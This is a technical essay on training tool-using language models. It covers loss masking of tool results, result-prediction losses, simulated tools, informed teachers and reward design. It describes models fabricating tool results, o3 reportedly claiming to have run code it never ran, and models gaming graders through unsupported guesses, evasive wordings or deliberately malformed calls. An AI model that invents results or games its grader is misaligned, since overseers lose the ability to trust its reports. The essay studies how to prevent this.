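The ECHO term affects tool results differently from the reinforcement learning loss in Search-R1's unmasked runs. Suppose that `get_stock` correctly returns 37 and the attempt later fails for another reason, with an advantage of −1. If the reinforcement learning loss includes results, training lowers the probability of 37 in that position. The ECHO term raises it, whatever the outcome of the attempt. The two findings are therefore compatible. Adjusting the probability of search results according to later success did harm, while adding a small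 loss for predicting terminal output helped.

Predicting tool results seems to help most when a model has seen few demonstrations. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@1 of 5.17% with ECHO, compared with 2.70% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the figures were 10.79% with ECHO and 5.17% without it. For an 8B model that had already trained on about 15,000 expert transcripts, pass@1 rose only from 7.64% to 7.87%. Zhang and colleagues also tried the ECHO loss after ordinary fine-tuning, with mixed results. Their 4B model's pass@1 rose from 5.6% to 5.9%. Their 8B model's pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 9.6%, though its pass@16 rose from 23.6% to 25.8%.

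The weight on this loss has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues found a useful range between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless actions whose output was easy to predict. An agent can reduce the loss by understanding the terminal better or by running trivial commands, and a high weight favours the trivial commands.

They also continued training one model with only the prediction term and no reward for solving tasks. Success rose by 3.8 points on unseen tasks of a familiar kind. It rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two of three unfamiliar kinds and fell by 3.9 points on the third. For the unfamiliar tasks, they kept only attempts in which every tool call was valid, because otherwise the model would have learned mostly to predict the errors from its own malformed calls.

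### Unpredictable tokens inside a result

Both methods give the same weight to a folder listing that the agent could have predicted as to a random order number, which nobody could predict. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. Their method, PaW, adds result prediction to reinforcement learning but trains only on results that follow actions the model was unsure about. It also replaces the ordinary loss on each token, $-\log p$, with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded token. Tokens are dropped from the loss once $p$ passes a set threshold.

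The ordinary loss pushes on the model's score for the recorded token with strength $1 - p$, while PaW's loss pushes with strength $p(1 - p)$.

| Token in the result | Probability $p$ | Push, ordinary loss | Push, PaW loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a random order number | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| The stock level 37 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A familiar field name | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The ordinary loss pushes the model almost as hard as possible towards a random identifier, which the model can learn only by memorising it. PaW's loss gives the identifier almost no weight, and Lu and colleagues report that this loss worked better than the ordinary one. Adding PaW to a standard reinforcement learning method raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 70.0% to 77.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 80.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On search-based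 questions, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score by only 0.9 points.

PaW's loss gives less protection for values that are common but uncertain, as a calculation on K-417 shows. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives 37, 12 and 0 their true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average of $1 - p$ is

$$1 - (0.5\,q_{37} + 0.3\,q_{12} + 0.2\,q_{0})$$

where each $q$ is the probability that the model gives to that value. This is lowest when $q_{37}$ is 1, so the loss favours complete confidence in the commonest value. The threshold stops the push once 37 becomes likely enough, but the model can still end up surer of 37 than the data justifies. A developer who wants to leave live values out of the loss can do so directly, by setting the mask to 0 for the quantity field and keeping the rest of the result as a target. That needs only a list of the fields that the call doesn't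 determine.

### Whether a model writes the results it learned to predict

In a chat format, the model marks the end of its turn after a call, and the harness then adds the result as a separate message. For an invented result to appear at that point, the model has to continue past the end of its turn, the software has to let it, and the model has to write something that looks like a result. The mask on results directly affects only the last of these. If the model correctly ends its turn with probability $s$, and writes a result with probability $g$ when it fails to, then without any other stop the rate per call is

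$$(1 - s)\,g$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that training on results raises $g$ from 0.3 to 0.9. With $s$ at 0.999, the rate of invented results rises from 3 to 9 in 10,000 calls. If the results are masked but a mistake also masks the end-of-turn token, and $s$ falls to 0.7, the rate is 900 in 10,000, even with $g$ at 0.3. Checking that the end-of-turn token is trained on is therefore at least as important as checking that the results are masked.

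Masking results also doesn't remove a model's ability to write them, because pretraining puts a loss on nearly all text, including terminal logs. Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well models predicted the terminal output in another model's transcripts. On tasks like those in training, Qwen3-8B had an average loss of 0.29 per token before any reinforcement learning, or a typical probability of about 75% for each correct token. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the loss, but ECHO, which trains on results, reduced it to 0.07, or about 93%. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with results masked made their model somewhat worse at this prediction than the base model.

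Role markers probably help prevent invented results. A chat template puts a marker for the tool or user before each result, and if those marker tokens stay masked, the model is never trained to open a tool message. The format of the results could undo some of this benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' data, every result begins with the same short header, which the model learned to predict very easily, so a model that ran past its turn would be able to reproduce the start of a result. The risk is greater in formats like Toolformer's and Search-R1's, where the result continues the same stream of text with no end-of-turn token before it, so the software has to stop generation.

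In their appendices, Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of the model's commands, the length of its attempts, its repeated commands, and how often it retried a command after an error. They did not measure how often a model wrote terminal output itself or claimed output that it never received. ECHO's main results are pass rates, prediction error, timeouts and length, and PaW's are task scores, none of which count invented results.

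The task scores are some indirect evidence against frequent invention. An agent that regularly made up terminal output would act on false information about the machine and fail more often, and the models trained on results did about as well as the others. But these models failed more than 85% of single attempts, so a modest rate of invention could easily go unnoticed. A model trained on results alone, as a further control, solved no tasks. It may have written terminal output where commands belonged, or it may have forgotten how to format a command. The published figures don't show which.

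Stopping generation after each call also doesn't prevent invented values when the call runs and returns an empty reply. The model writes next, and it may state a number. A model that has learned the distribution of stock levels in tool results might also draw on it when answering, because the same parameters produce the results and the answer. It might not, though, because an empty reply is a different context from a call with nothing after it. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same complete transcripts, one with $\lambda$ at 0 and one at 1, and counting the values each states after an empty reply. Running both copies without the software's stop would also show how often each continues into a result. Harnesses that let a model answer before its call runs accidentally give it the same chance to invent a result.

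Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends on the tools. `get_stock` mostly returns a number that can't be predicted from the call, so training on it teaches the model almost nothing useful, and masking is the sensible default. For a command-line agent that will go on to reinforcement learning, there is early evidence from small Qwen models that training on results helps. A developer who wants that benefit should start with a low weight on result tokens, leave unpredictable fields out of the loss, and measure how often the model invents results before and after training.

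### Checking the mask in an implementation

After choosing a rule, a developer still has to confirm that the code follows it. Verma recommends recording who wrote each segment while assembling the transcript, because it is easy to make mistakes when working this out later from one long string. In a dataset where 90% of the tokens are tool output, one indexing mistake can mask every token or none.

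The most useful check is to print each decoded token of a few examples beside its mask value. For the complete K-417 transcript under the usual rule, the printout should look like this, with neighbouring tokens grouped:

| Decoded text | Mask |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tool list and question | 0 |
| Marker that opens the model's turn | 0 |
| Call to `get_stock` with K-417 | 1 |
| Marker that ends the model's turn | 1 |
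| Tool message: its opening marker, the 37 and its closing marker | 0 |
| Marker that opens the model's turn | 0 |
| "There are 37 units." | 1 |
| Marker that ends the model's turn | 1 |

The mask's boundaries need the closest checking. If the mask is one position too late, the loss excludes the first token of the tool call and includes the first token of the tool message. Training then teaches the model to open a tool message right after its own turn, a habit that role markers should prevent. Counting the targets would miss this error because their total stays the same.

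Two common faults remove the end-of-turn token from the loss. The first occurs when a developer adds markers to a template such as Qwen3.5's, so that the training library can find the assistant's text, but puts the closing marker before the end-of-turn token. That token then falls outside the marked span. The second can occur when a tokenizer uses the same token to end a turn and to pad the examples in a batch to the same length. Code that masks every padding token by its ID then also masks every real end-of-turn token. In either case, the model still learns to write good calls, but its training no longer teaches it to stop after them.

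Next, the developer should confirm that the model can still read the masked results. One way is to run the model on the transcript, then change only the 37 in the tool message to 12 and run it again. The probability of "37" in the answer should change. If it is identical to the last decimal place, the code has probably hidden the result with the attention mask, and every answer in the dataset now trains the model to report results it can't see. The test needs no training and takes a few seconds. It should use the trainer's own code, since a separate script might build the attention mask correctly when the trainer doesn't.

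The token count that divides the summed loss also needs checking. If the code masks tool results in the sum but still includes them in the count, an example with 90% tool output has a tenth of the influence it should, and the model learns least from the transcripts with the longest results. In reinforcement learning, the loss often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to that penalty too, because otherwise the retrieved passages would still affect training through it.

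A last check is to have the partly trained model generate its own output, because the loss can look normal even when that output is broken. Given the K-417 question, the model should write a valid tool call and then stop.

### Why no mask repairs a deleted result

All of these checks can pass on version three, where the pipeline deleted the result but kept the answer. The mask only multiplies the loss on the quantity by a value $m$, so it cannot put the missing result back into the context.

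When $m$ is 1, the lowest average loss on the quantity is 1.03 nats, and the model that reaches it answers 37, 12 or 0 in their usual proportions. When $m$ is 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.103 nats, but the same model reaches it, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which model minimizes it. Only setting $m$ to 0 removes the training signal, and then the model learns nothing about the quantity from the example.

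A lower weight helps when other examples show the model a better response in the same context. In the earlier dataset, 900 examples state a value without a result and 100 say that the result is missing. If the developer gives the 900 a weight of 0.1, they count as 90, and an ideal learner says the result is missing in 100 cases out of 190, or 53% of the time, up from 10%. The improvement comes from the other 100 examples. To apply the weights, the developer must already know which 900 are faulty, and rewriting those would do more good.

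The mask also doesn't help when the writer of a target had other information that the model lacks. For example, a teacher model may write the reasoning that comes before a tool call after seeing the call's result. The usual rule correctly gives this reasoning a mask of 1, because it is the model's own text. The mask records only who wrote each token, so finding this fault requires knowing what the writer had read.

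## Using simulated tools and better-informed teachers

Developers can more easily know what the writer of an answer had read when they generate the transcripts instead of collecting them. They often do this because real tools can be slow, expensive or unsafe to run thousands of times. An ordering tool, for example, would place thousands of real orders. Instead, one language model plays the user, another the assistant and a third the tool. Tang and colleagues (2023) used this arrangement in *ToolAlpaca* to collect about 3,900 examples of tool use, with the model playing the tool making up each reply.

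With simulated tools, the developer controls what each model reads. However, the model playing the tool often has private notes about the simulated world, and information from those notes can end up in the assistant's answers.

### How a simulated tool works

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including search engines, command lines and tool servers. The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions. At each step, the simulator receives a system prompt, the history and the latest call, then generates what the tool would return. The system prompt can specify the starting state, such as the contents of a database, and which calls should fail. The assistant is a separate model that receives only the returned text.

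The Qwen Team's stated aim was to create many more environments, along with conditions that real tools seldom produce, such as intermittent errors and results spread over several pages. The team did not list saving money as an aim.

Simulators still get many facts wrong. The Qwen Team compared simulated results with real ones in 2,170 test cases and scored the simulated ones from 0 to 100. Their larger model had the highest average score of the 16 models tested, at 58.71. No model scored above 37.82 on search results, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities the judges rated.

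### A false result can be good training data

An assistant can learn to read tool results by training on results that a simulator invents. Suppose the simulator's private notes list 37 units of K-417. The table shows four transcripts that a pipeline might produce.

| Tool result in the assistant's context | Recorded answer | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| 37, as in the notes | 37 units | Report the result |
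| 52, invented by the simulator | 52 units | Report the result |
| Timeout error | 37 units, taken from the notes | State a number without a result |
| 52, invented by the simulator | 37 units, taken from the notes | Disregard the result |

The answer in the second transcript is wrong about the simulated warehouse, but the context fully supports it. The answer in the third is correct, but the assistant could only have guessed 37. A fact-checker that compared answers with the notes would reject the second transcript and approve the third, but preventing invented results requires the opposite.

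The third kind of transcript can arise when one model writes all the parts in a single pass, because the text it writes for the assistant draws on everything it has read. It can also arise when a script uses the answer from the notes as the target. Tool calls can have the same fault, as when a model that has read the customer database looks up the right account before the simulated customer has given an account number.

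Simulated results need to agree with one another. If the simulator reports 52 units and the user then orders ten, the next lookup should return 42. If it returns 47, the assistant's writer has to invent a reason for the difference. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) measured this drift in two kinds of simulator, using automatic checks on the simulated state. Pass rates fell from about 96–97% in the first five turns to 89–92% after turn 25. For a stock tool, the developer can avoid most of the drift by keeping quantities in an ordinary database and letting the model write only the surrounding text.

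The assistant may also remember invented results from training. Masking the tool result doesn't prevent this, because the answer repeats the invented fact and is itself a training target. The Qwen Team raise this worry about simulated search engines, which return plausible false statements about real things. To avoid the problem, they built about 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. One is set in a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. An agent can't confuse such facts with real ones, and it has to search for them because it can't answer from memory.

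Agents trained in these worlds got better at real searches. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which an agent fills in tables from the web, a 35-billion-parameter model's score for individual cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same starting model reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine. The simulator also deliberately left details out of its search summaries, so the fictional results were not the only difference between the two setups. Agents that trained with the simulator learned to open more full pages, while those that trained with the live engine learned to open fewer. The experiment shows that false results can teach useful search habits, but it did not count how often the agents invented results.

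A simulator was much less useful for training when it lacked information about the world it was simulating. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, training with an uninstructed simulator lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the Qwen Team gave the simulator a summary of the hidden state and instructions for each turn, the score rose to 36.1.

Private notes are therefore useful, as long as they reach the assistant only through tool results. The Qwen Team's search simulator holds the answer the assistant is looking for and is instructed not to reveal it too early. If the answer leaks into an unrelated search result, the assistant learns that careless searches succeed, but a search result still supports its final answer. If the answer leaks directly into the assistant's own text, the assistant learns to guess.

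### Teachers that know more than the student

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest form the teacher writes transcripts and the student learns to reproduce them, so the earlier result about imitating a better-informed demonstrator applies directly. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, use the score

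$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything before token $y_t$. A positive score means that the teacher finds the token likelier than the student does, and training raises its probability. A negative score lowers it.

Developers sometimes give the teacher extra information, such as the correct answer, a later tool result or the full state of the system. This makes its scores more accurate, but the student has to match the teacher's predictions without that information. Suppose the stock lookup fails, the student writes "12" with a probability of 0.3, and the teacher's context includes a note giving the value as 37. If the teacher gives 12 a probability of 0.005, the score is $\ln(0.005/0.3) \approx -4.1$. In another transcript the note gives the value as 12, so the same guess gets a positive score, even though nothing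 in the student's context distinguishes the two cases.

What the student learns in the long run depends on how the training compares the two models. A student that imitates the teacher's writing ends up with the ordinary average derived earlier, in which each hidden result counts as often as it occurs. The on-policy method measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the student to the teacher. With $o$ as the extra text, $c$ as the student's context and $p_T$ as the teacher's probabilities, its lowest point is a geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1:

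$$q(y \mid c) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_o p(o \mid c)\,\log p_T(y \mid c, o)\Big)$$

In a geometric average, one very low probability makes the whole product low. The table shows both averages for K-417, where the hidden result is 37, 12 or 0 in the usual 50%, 30% and 20% of cases. It treats each reply as a single token.

| Reply | Teacher shown 37 | Teacher shown 12 | Teacher shown 0 | Student, ordinary average | Student, geometric average |
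|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "37" | 98% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 59% |
| "12" | 0.5% | 98% | 0.5% | 30% | 21% |
| "0" | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 20% | 12% |
| "I have no result" | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

A student that began by admitting the missing result nine times in ten would end up admitting it 1% or 8% of the time. On-policy training does somewhat better because the teacher always gives the admission a higher probability than a wrong number. That advantage depends on the teacher giving the admission a probability of 1%. A teacher that can read the result is unlikely to say that there isn't one, and if it gives the admission a probability of 0.01%, the student would make it only about 0.1% of the time under the geometric average. Training on the student's own attempts also can't reinforce an admission that the student never writes.

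### Teachers shown the true or the wrong next result

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether a teacher's extra information has to be correct. They used self-distillation, in which the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, here Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran the test in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks also used in the experiments on predicting tool results.

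Each of the two students read the task, the history and an action, such as opening a drawer, and predicted what the environment would return. The teacher read the same text plus a result that its prompt labelled as the ground truth. This was the true next result for one student and a real result from a different moment in the data for the other. The loss covered only the predicted result. Che and colleagues then had both students carry out household tasks.

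| Measure | Before training | Teacher shown the true result | Teacher shown a mismatched result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions judged correct | 45.75% | 59.10% | 43.80% |
| Single attempts that succeeded, with possible actions listed | 11.48% | 29.29% | 26.69% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, with actions listed | 56.20% | 72.99% | 75.55% |
| Single attempts that succeeded, without the list | 0.02% | 4.77% | 4.90% |

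The wrong information lowered the student's prediction accuracy by 15 points but hardly affected its success at the tasks. Che and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. A student rewarded for predicting mismatched results succeeded in 34.55% of single attempts, compared with 37.30% for one rewarded for predicting true results. Even coin-flip rewards raised the success rate to 30.41%. Much of the gain therefore came from something other than learning how the household works. The trained models considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often.

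A better task score is therefore weak evidence that showing the teacher hidden information did no harm. The student can predict some results in this experiment from the action, such as the report that an apple is now hot, but it can only guess others, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Che and colleagues did not measure whether either student later claimed to have seen a result that the environment never returned.

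Their data gives limited evidence on how students express uncertainty. They counted how often a model proposed an action in its reasoning and then abandoned it. With the actions listed, the rate rose from 6.0% of steps to 11.7% after training with the true result and 10.3% with the mismatched one. An independent review confirmed only 40 of 60 such labels. The informed teacher did not make the student's reasoning more decisive here. However, the loss didn't cover the reasoning, and abandoning an action is different from admitting that a result is missing. A teacher that scores the final answer can discourage such admissions much more directly.

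Che and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies of self-distillation in mathematics. Ichihara and colleagues found that a teacher given the solution to a different problem remained competitive with one given the right solution. Harne and colleagues found that a reference solution pulls the teacher towards that particular solution rather than correct solutions in general. Both findings suggest that extra text changes how a teacher scores in ways that have little to do with the facts in the text.

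### Giving the teacher only what the student will see

The most direct remedy is to remove the extra text that only the teacher sees. If the stock lookup timed out, the teacher should see the timeout and no notes. If the teacher then admits the result is missing 90% of the time, the student learns to admit it 90% of the time too, because there is no hidden text left to average over. The teacher still has to be honest, since one that guesses when a lookup fails will teach the student to guess.

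When the teacher writes whole answers, the developer should first prepare the student's context by removing the simulator's notes, applying the length limit and rendering the messages in the student's chat template. The teacher then writes its answer from the remaining messages. If the teacher is from another model family, the developer can render the same messages in the teacher's own template. Shortening the transcript after the answer is written would recreate the original fault, because the student would train on answers that may rely on tool results it never saw.

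Filtering can also bring hidden information back into the training data. Suppose a teacher that hasn't seen the result writes 1,000 answers about K-417, of which 900 report that the result is missing, 50 give 37, 30 give 12 and 20 give 0. A filter that keeps only answers matching the notes will discard the 900 accurate reports and keep the 50 answers that give 37, so every remaining example states a number without support. When a lookup fails, the filter should accept answers that accurately report the failure.

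Kong and colleagues follow the first remedy, since their teacher scores each token from the same history the student had, but their experiments show that other faults can remain. They used a larger teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on household tasks, then tested the model on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated customers. Its success rate fell from 41.5% to 6.6%. In 55.8% of 800 transcripts, the model made a tool call that depended on information or permission the customer hadn't yet given.

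In one transcript, the student asked for a user ID and, in the same message, looked up `sara_doe_496`, an example from the tool's description. The harness sent only the call, so the question was never delivered. The teacher made this kind of mistake in only 3 of 800 transcripts. Household tasks have no customer to wait for, so the student had learned to get all its information by acting. When Kong and colleagues added customer-service tasks and a teacher for them, success rose to 68.9% and reviewers found no such calls. These calls contain invented or premature arguments rather than invented results, but both come from the same habit of continuing without information that should have come from outside.

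### Dropping the teacher's negative feedback

A developer might ignore all of an informed teacher's negative scores for fear that it will score honest admissions negatively. Kong and colleagues tried this for a different reason, to find out whether negative feedback on household tasks was what made the student worse at customer service.

Their variant replaced each negative score with zero and kept the positive ones, so training no longer directly lowered the probability of tokens that had received negative scores. After 20 training updates, the student succeeded at 80.0% of household tasks but only 3.6% of customer-service tasks, where the ordinary method had reached 11.5% at the same point.

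Of 8,573 well-formed tool calls in the customer-service test, 7,531 named a tool that was not on the supplied list. These calls appeared in 726 of the 800 transcripts. Some used generic names such as `call_tool` and `action`. The household tool also takes an argument named `action`.

These are errors in the call, not fabricated tool results. A student that writes `call_tool` might still report the resulting error accurately.

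It is also hard to say how much of the damage came from the missing negative feedback, because the remaining feedback was much weaker overall. On a fixed set of examples, the variant kept only 11.5% of the total strength of the scores. Kong and colleagues also do not give a count of absent tool names for the ordinary method. Customer-service success was better, at 29.9%, when they left out only the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen most while the teacher itself was learning household tasks. This result is a reason to fix what the teacher reads before discarding its negative feedback.

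### Adding the missing state to the context

The other way to close the gap is to give the student the information the teacher had. Deshpande did this when training simulators. A simulator has the K-417 problem in its plainest form, because it is trained to produce real tool results, which came from a database it can't access.

Deshpande's dataset has 239,403 trajectories from nine environments. For most trajectories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a "hindsight instruction" after reading the trajectory, describing the information that would have been enough to predict the next result. This can include database rows, tool definitions and company rules. Claude could use the real outcome to decide what was relevant, but was told not to quote it word for word. It was also told to include irrelevant material, such as neighbouring rows, so that the simulator has to find the relevant parts.

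For the stock tool, the instruction might contain a short table with 37 units of K-417, 12 of K-418 and 5 of K-419. After a call for K-417, the simulator can predict 37 by reading the table, so the target is now supported. Two annotators compared trajectories with and without the added instructions and approved of 87% of the trajectories with them. Most of their objections concerned results that were already predictable, such as the output of a repeated command.

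Deshpande left about 17% of the final training examples without a hindsight instruction so that the simulator would keep its general ability to approximate. Those examples train it to make up plausible values, which a simulator is supposed to do, although this is a fault in a stock assistant.

This difference limits how far the remedy carries over. Training a simulator with a description of the state is sound because the simulator will also receive one in use. A stock assistant normally won't have the warehouse table in its context. If the developer adds the table in training, the assistant learns to read a table that will be absent later, and may learn to skip the call to `get_stock`. The developer should instead supply the missing state as the result of a tool call, as it will appear in use.

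## Rewarding only what real tool results support

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which contain the results its tools actually returned. No annotator or teacher with extra information wrote the text, so this removes the mismatch behind version three of the stock transcript. A similar mismatch can return through the reward, because the scoring program often has information the model didn't have, such as the right answer, or is missing some that the model had, such as a tool's error message.

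### What a lucky guess earns

Suppose the lookup for K-417 times out, and training scores the final answer against an answer key. Let $R(y, o)$ be the score of answer $y$ when the missing result is $o$. A model that answers with probabilities $q(y \mid c)$ has an expected score of

$$\sum_y q(y \mid c) \sum_o p(o \mid c)\,R(y, o)$$

The inner sum is the average score of one answer over all the results that could be missing. If only the right quantity earns a point, "37" has the highest average, so the total is highest when the model always guesses "37". Supervised fine-tuning on answers with deleted results instead teaches a mixture of the three values. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens the reward's push toward a single guess but doesn't reverse it.

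Other stock levels are harder to predict. The table gives the expected reward after a failed lookup when the model's best guess has a 30% or 90% chance of being right.

| Scoring rule after a failed lookup | Guess, 30% chance | Guess, 90% chance | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer +1, anything else 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Right answer +1, wrong answer −1, admission 0 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
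| Any quantity that no tool returned −1, even if right | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A penalty for wrong answers deters only guesses that are too likely to be wrong. With a penalty of $w$ points, guessing still raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds $w/(1+w)$, which is 50% for a one-point penalty. Under the third rule, the chance of being right doesn't matter, but applying the rule requires a record of what the tool returned.

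The same rules also affect what a single training step encourages. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, runs several attempts at each task and bases each attempt's advantage on its score minus the group's average. Suppose the lookup fails in all ten attempts at a task. The model guesses in nine of them, three times correctly, and admits the failure in the other. Under the first rule the average score is 0.3, so before any rescaling the correct guesses have an advantage of +0.7, while the wrong guesses and the admission have −0.3. Training therefore discourages the admission as strongly as a wrong guess. Under the third rule the admission has an advantage of +0.9 and every guess has −0.1.

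If all ten attempts guess, the third rule gives each of them −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that never admits a failure may therefore need some fine-tuning examples of admissions before this reward can make admissions more common.

### What the grader needs to read

A grader is the program, often another language model, that scores an attempt. Suppose the model replies, "The stock system shows 37 units." A grader given only this reply must score it the same whether the tool returned 37, an error or nothing. If the grader also gives higher scores to specific replies than to admissions of failure, training will favour inventing a result.

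Grading against an answer key doesn't solve this problem, because invented values that happen to be right still pass. They would also pass a fact-checker who had the simulator's notes. To tell whether the model reported a value or invented it, the grader needs the tool log, which should hold the exact text that the harness put into the model's context after each call. If the tool found 90 orders but the model received only 20, a grader that reads all 90 could reward the model for guessing about the other 70.

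The check doesn't have to be perfect to discourage guessing. Suppose the grader detects an unsupported quantity with probability $s$ and scores it −1, while the ones it misses earn a point if they are right. With a chance $p$ of being right, a guess then earns

$$-s + (1 - s)\,p$$

on average. This is negative once $s$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$, or 23% for a guess with a 30% chance and 47% for one with a 90% chance. These thresholds assume that the detection rate stays fixed. During training, the model may find wordings that the grader tends to miss, so the developer should keep measuring the rate on new attempts.

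The grader should also check admissions of failure. If every admission earned half the reward for a correct answer, a model with less than an even chance of finding the answer would do better by giving up. It could also claim that a working lookup had failed. The grader should therefore reward an admission only if the log shows a failure that the model didn't cause with a malformed call. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by sending malformed calls on purpose.

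### Searches that return nothing useful

Search-R1, whose masking experiment appeared earlier, rewards a model only for an exactly correct final answer. Further runs in 2026 repeated its training with two kinds of broken search engine, one that returned no documents and one that returned three unrelated documents for every query.

When searches returned unrelated documents, all three of the 3-billion-parameter base models went from about 1.1 searches per question to none within about 150 training steps. The documents misled the models and lowered their rewards. Empty results did neither, and the models kept searching. With PPO, another common reinforcement learning method, one base model increased from about 1.1 to 3.2 searches per question, and an instruction-tuned model reached 4.5 before its output broke down. Several other runs stayed near one search per question.

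The two search engines gave the models equally little evidence, but only the one that returned unrelated documents reduced their reward. After an empty search, a model still earned full marks for any correct answer it gave from memory. That is reasonable for trivia, but if the question were about a shop's current stock, the same rule would reward a guess. The runs measured the number of searches and correct answers, but not what the models claimed a search had returned, so they don't show how often the models invented results.

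Subtracting a small penalty for each search would discourage useless searches, but it could also encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and each search subtracts 0.1, a model that searches once and always finds the right quantity scores 0.9. A guess with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.95 on average, so the model does better by not searching.

The runs also showed that scoring only the final answer can miss a serious breakdown in reasoning. In one run, an instruction-tuned model had to say which of two magazines was a progressive quarterly. Its reasoning drifted into fragments of many languages and program code, but it named the right magazine and earned the reward. A random guess would have been right half the time. The same run contained 88 correct answers with similarly garbled reasoning.

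### The Reasoning Trap

A model can also get better at tasks it can complete while getting worse at declining those it can't. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 296 tools and requests that each needed one particular tool. In one setting, the model had no tools and the request named the missing one. In the other, it had only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a weather question. A language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the unsuitable one.

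The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether a model uses missing or unsuitable tools, not whether it fabricates results after a real call. A model can invent both a tool and its output, such as a clock function and the time it returned, but the benchmark doesn't count invented outputs separately.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tool tasks, with the same data and reward. One copy wrote out its reasoning before acting, and another called tools directly. The table also includes two attempts to repair the copy that reasoned.

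| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an unsuitable tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an added instruction not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

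Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem. Training with written reasoning raised the model's score on a separate multi-turn tool-calling benchmark from 13.6 to 23.5, and its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems without tools also raised both hallucination rates, so overfitting to tool tasks can't fully explain the problem.

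Yin and colleagues then compared existing models that differ in how much they reason. Two had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and two have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off.

| Comparison | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary, then R1-distilled | 34.8%, then 74.3% | 54.7%, then 78.7% |
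| Llama 3.1 8B: ordinary, then R1-distilled | 62.5%, then 96.3% | 99.7%, then 100% |
| Qwen3-8B: thinking off, then on | 4.1%, then 5.4% | 36.2%, then 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B: thinking off, then on | 5.1%, then 8.8% | 46.6%, then 50.7% |

Every rate went up, but some of the increases are small. With 296 requests, going from 4.1% to 5.4% means about four more replies.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning itself, not with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison of the two trained copies supports this, but the copy that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. Some of the gap in hallucination may therefore reflect how strongly training had reinforced calling tools. The prompt may also have contributed, because in the unsuitable-tool setting it instructed reasoning models to think and then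 make function calls, even though no available function fit.

Another explanation may be that every training task could be completed, so declining never earned a reward and training did nothing to preserve the habit. School mathematics problems have answers, and the synthetic tool tasks presumably did too. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding impossible tasks to the same training and rewarding the model for admitting that it can't complete them.

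The preference training used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The better reply called the tool if it was available and admitted it if the tool was missing. This cut hallucination with no tools from 90.2% to 55.8%, but it also lowered the reward on tool tasks by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues say that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Testing two fixes on a single model can't establish that, and they list changes to the reward among the methods they didn't test.

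### False claims of having run code

Yin and colleagues took up the question partly because of reports about OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. In April of that year, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-release o3 Model* that the model claimed to have run code when it had no tool to run it. A number presented as the output of code that never ran is a fabricated tool result in the strict sense.

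Transluce, an outside tester, couldn't vary how OpenAI had trained o3, so its explanations are hypotheses. One is that rewarding correct final answers encourages guessing. Another is that the software discards the model's reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asks how o3 got a number it gave two messages ago, the reasoning behind it is no longer in the context, so the model has to guess at its method. That would resemble a deleted tool result, except that the deletion happens during use and not in the training data.

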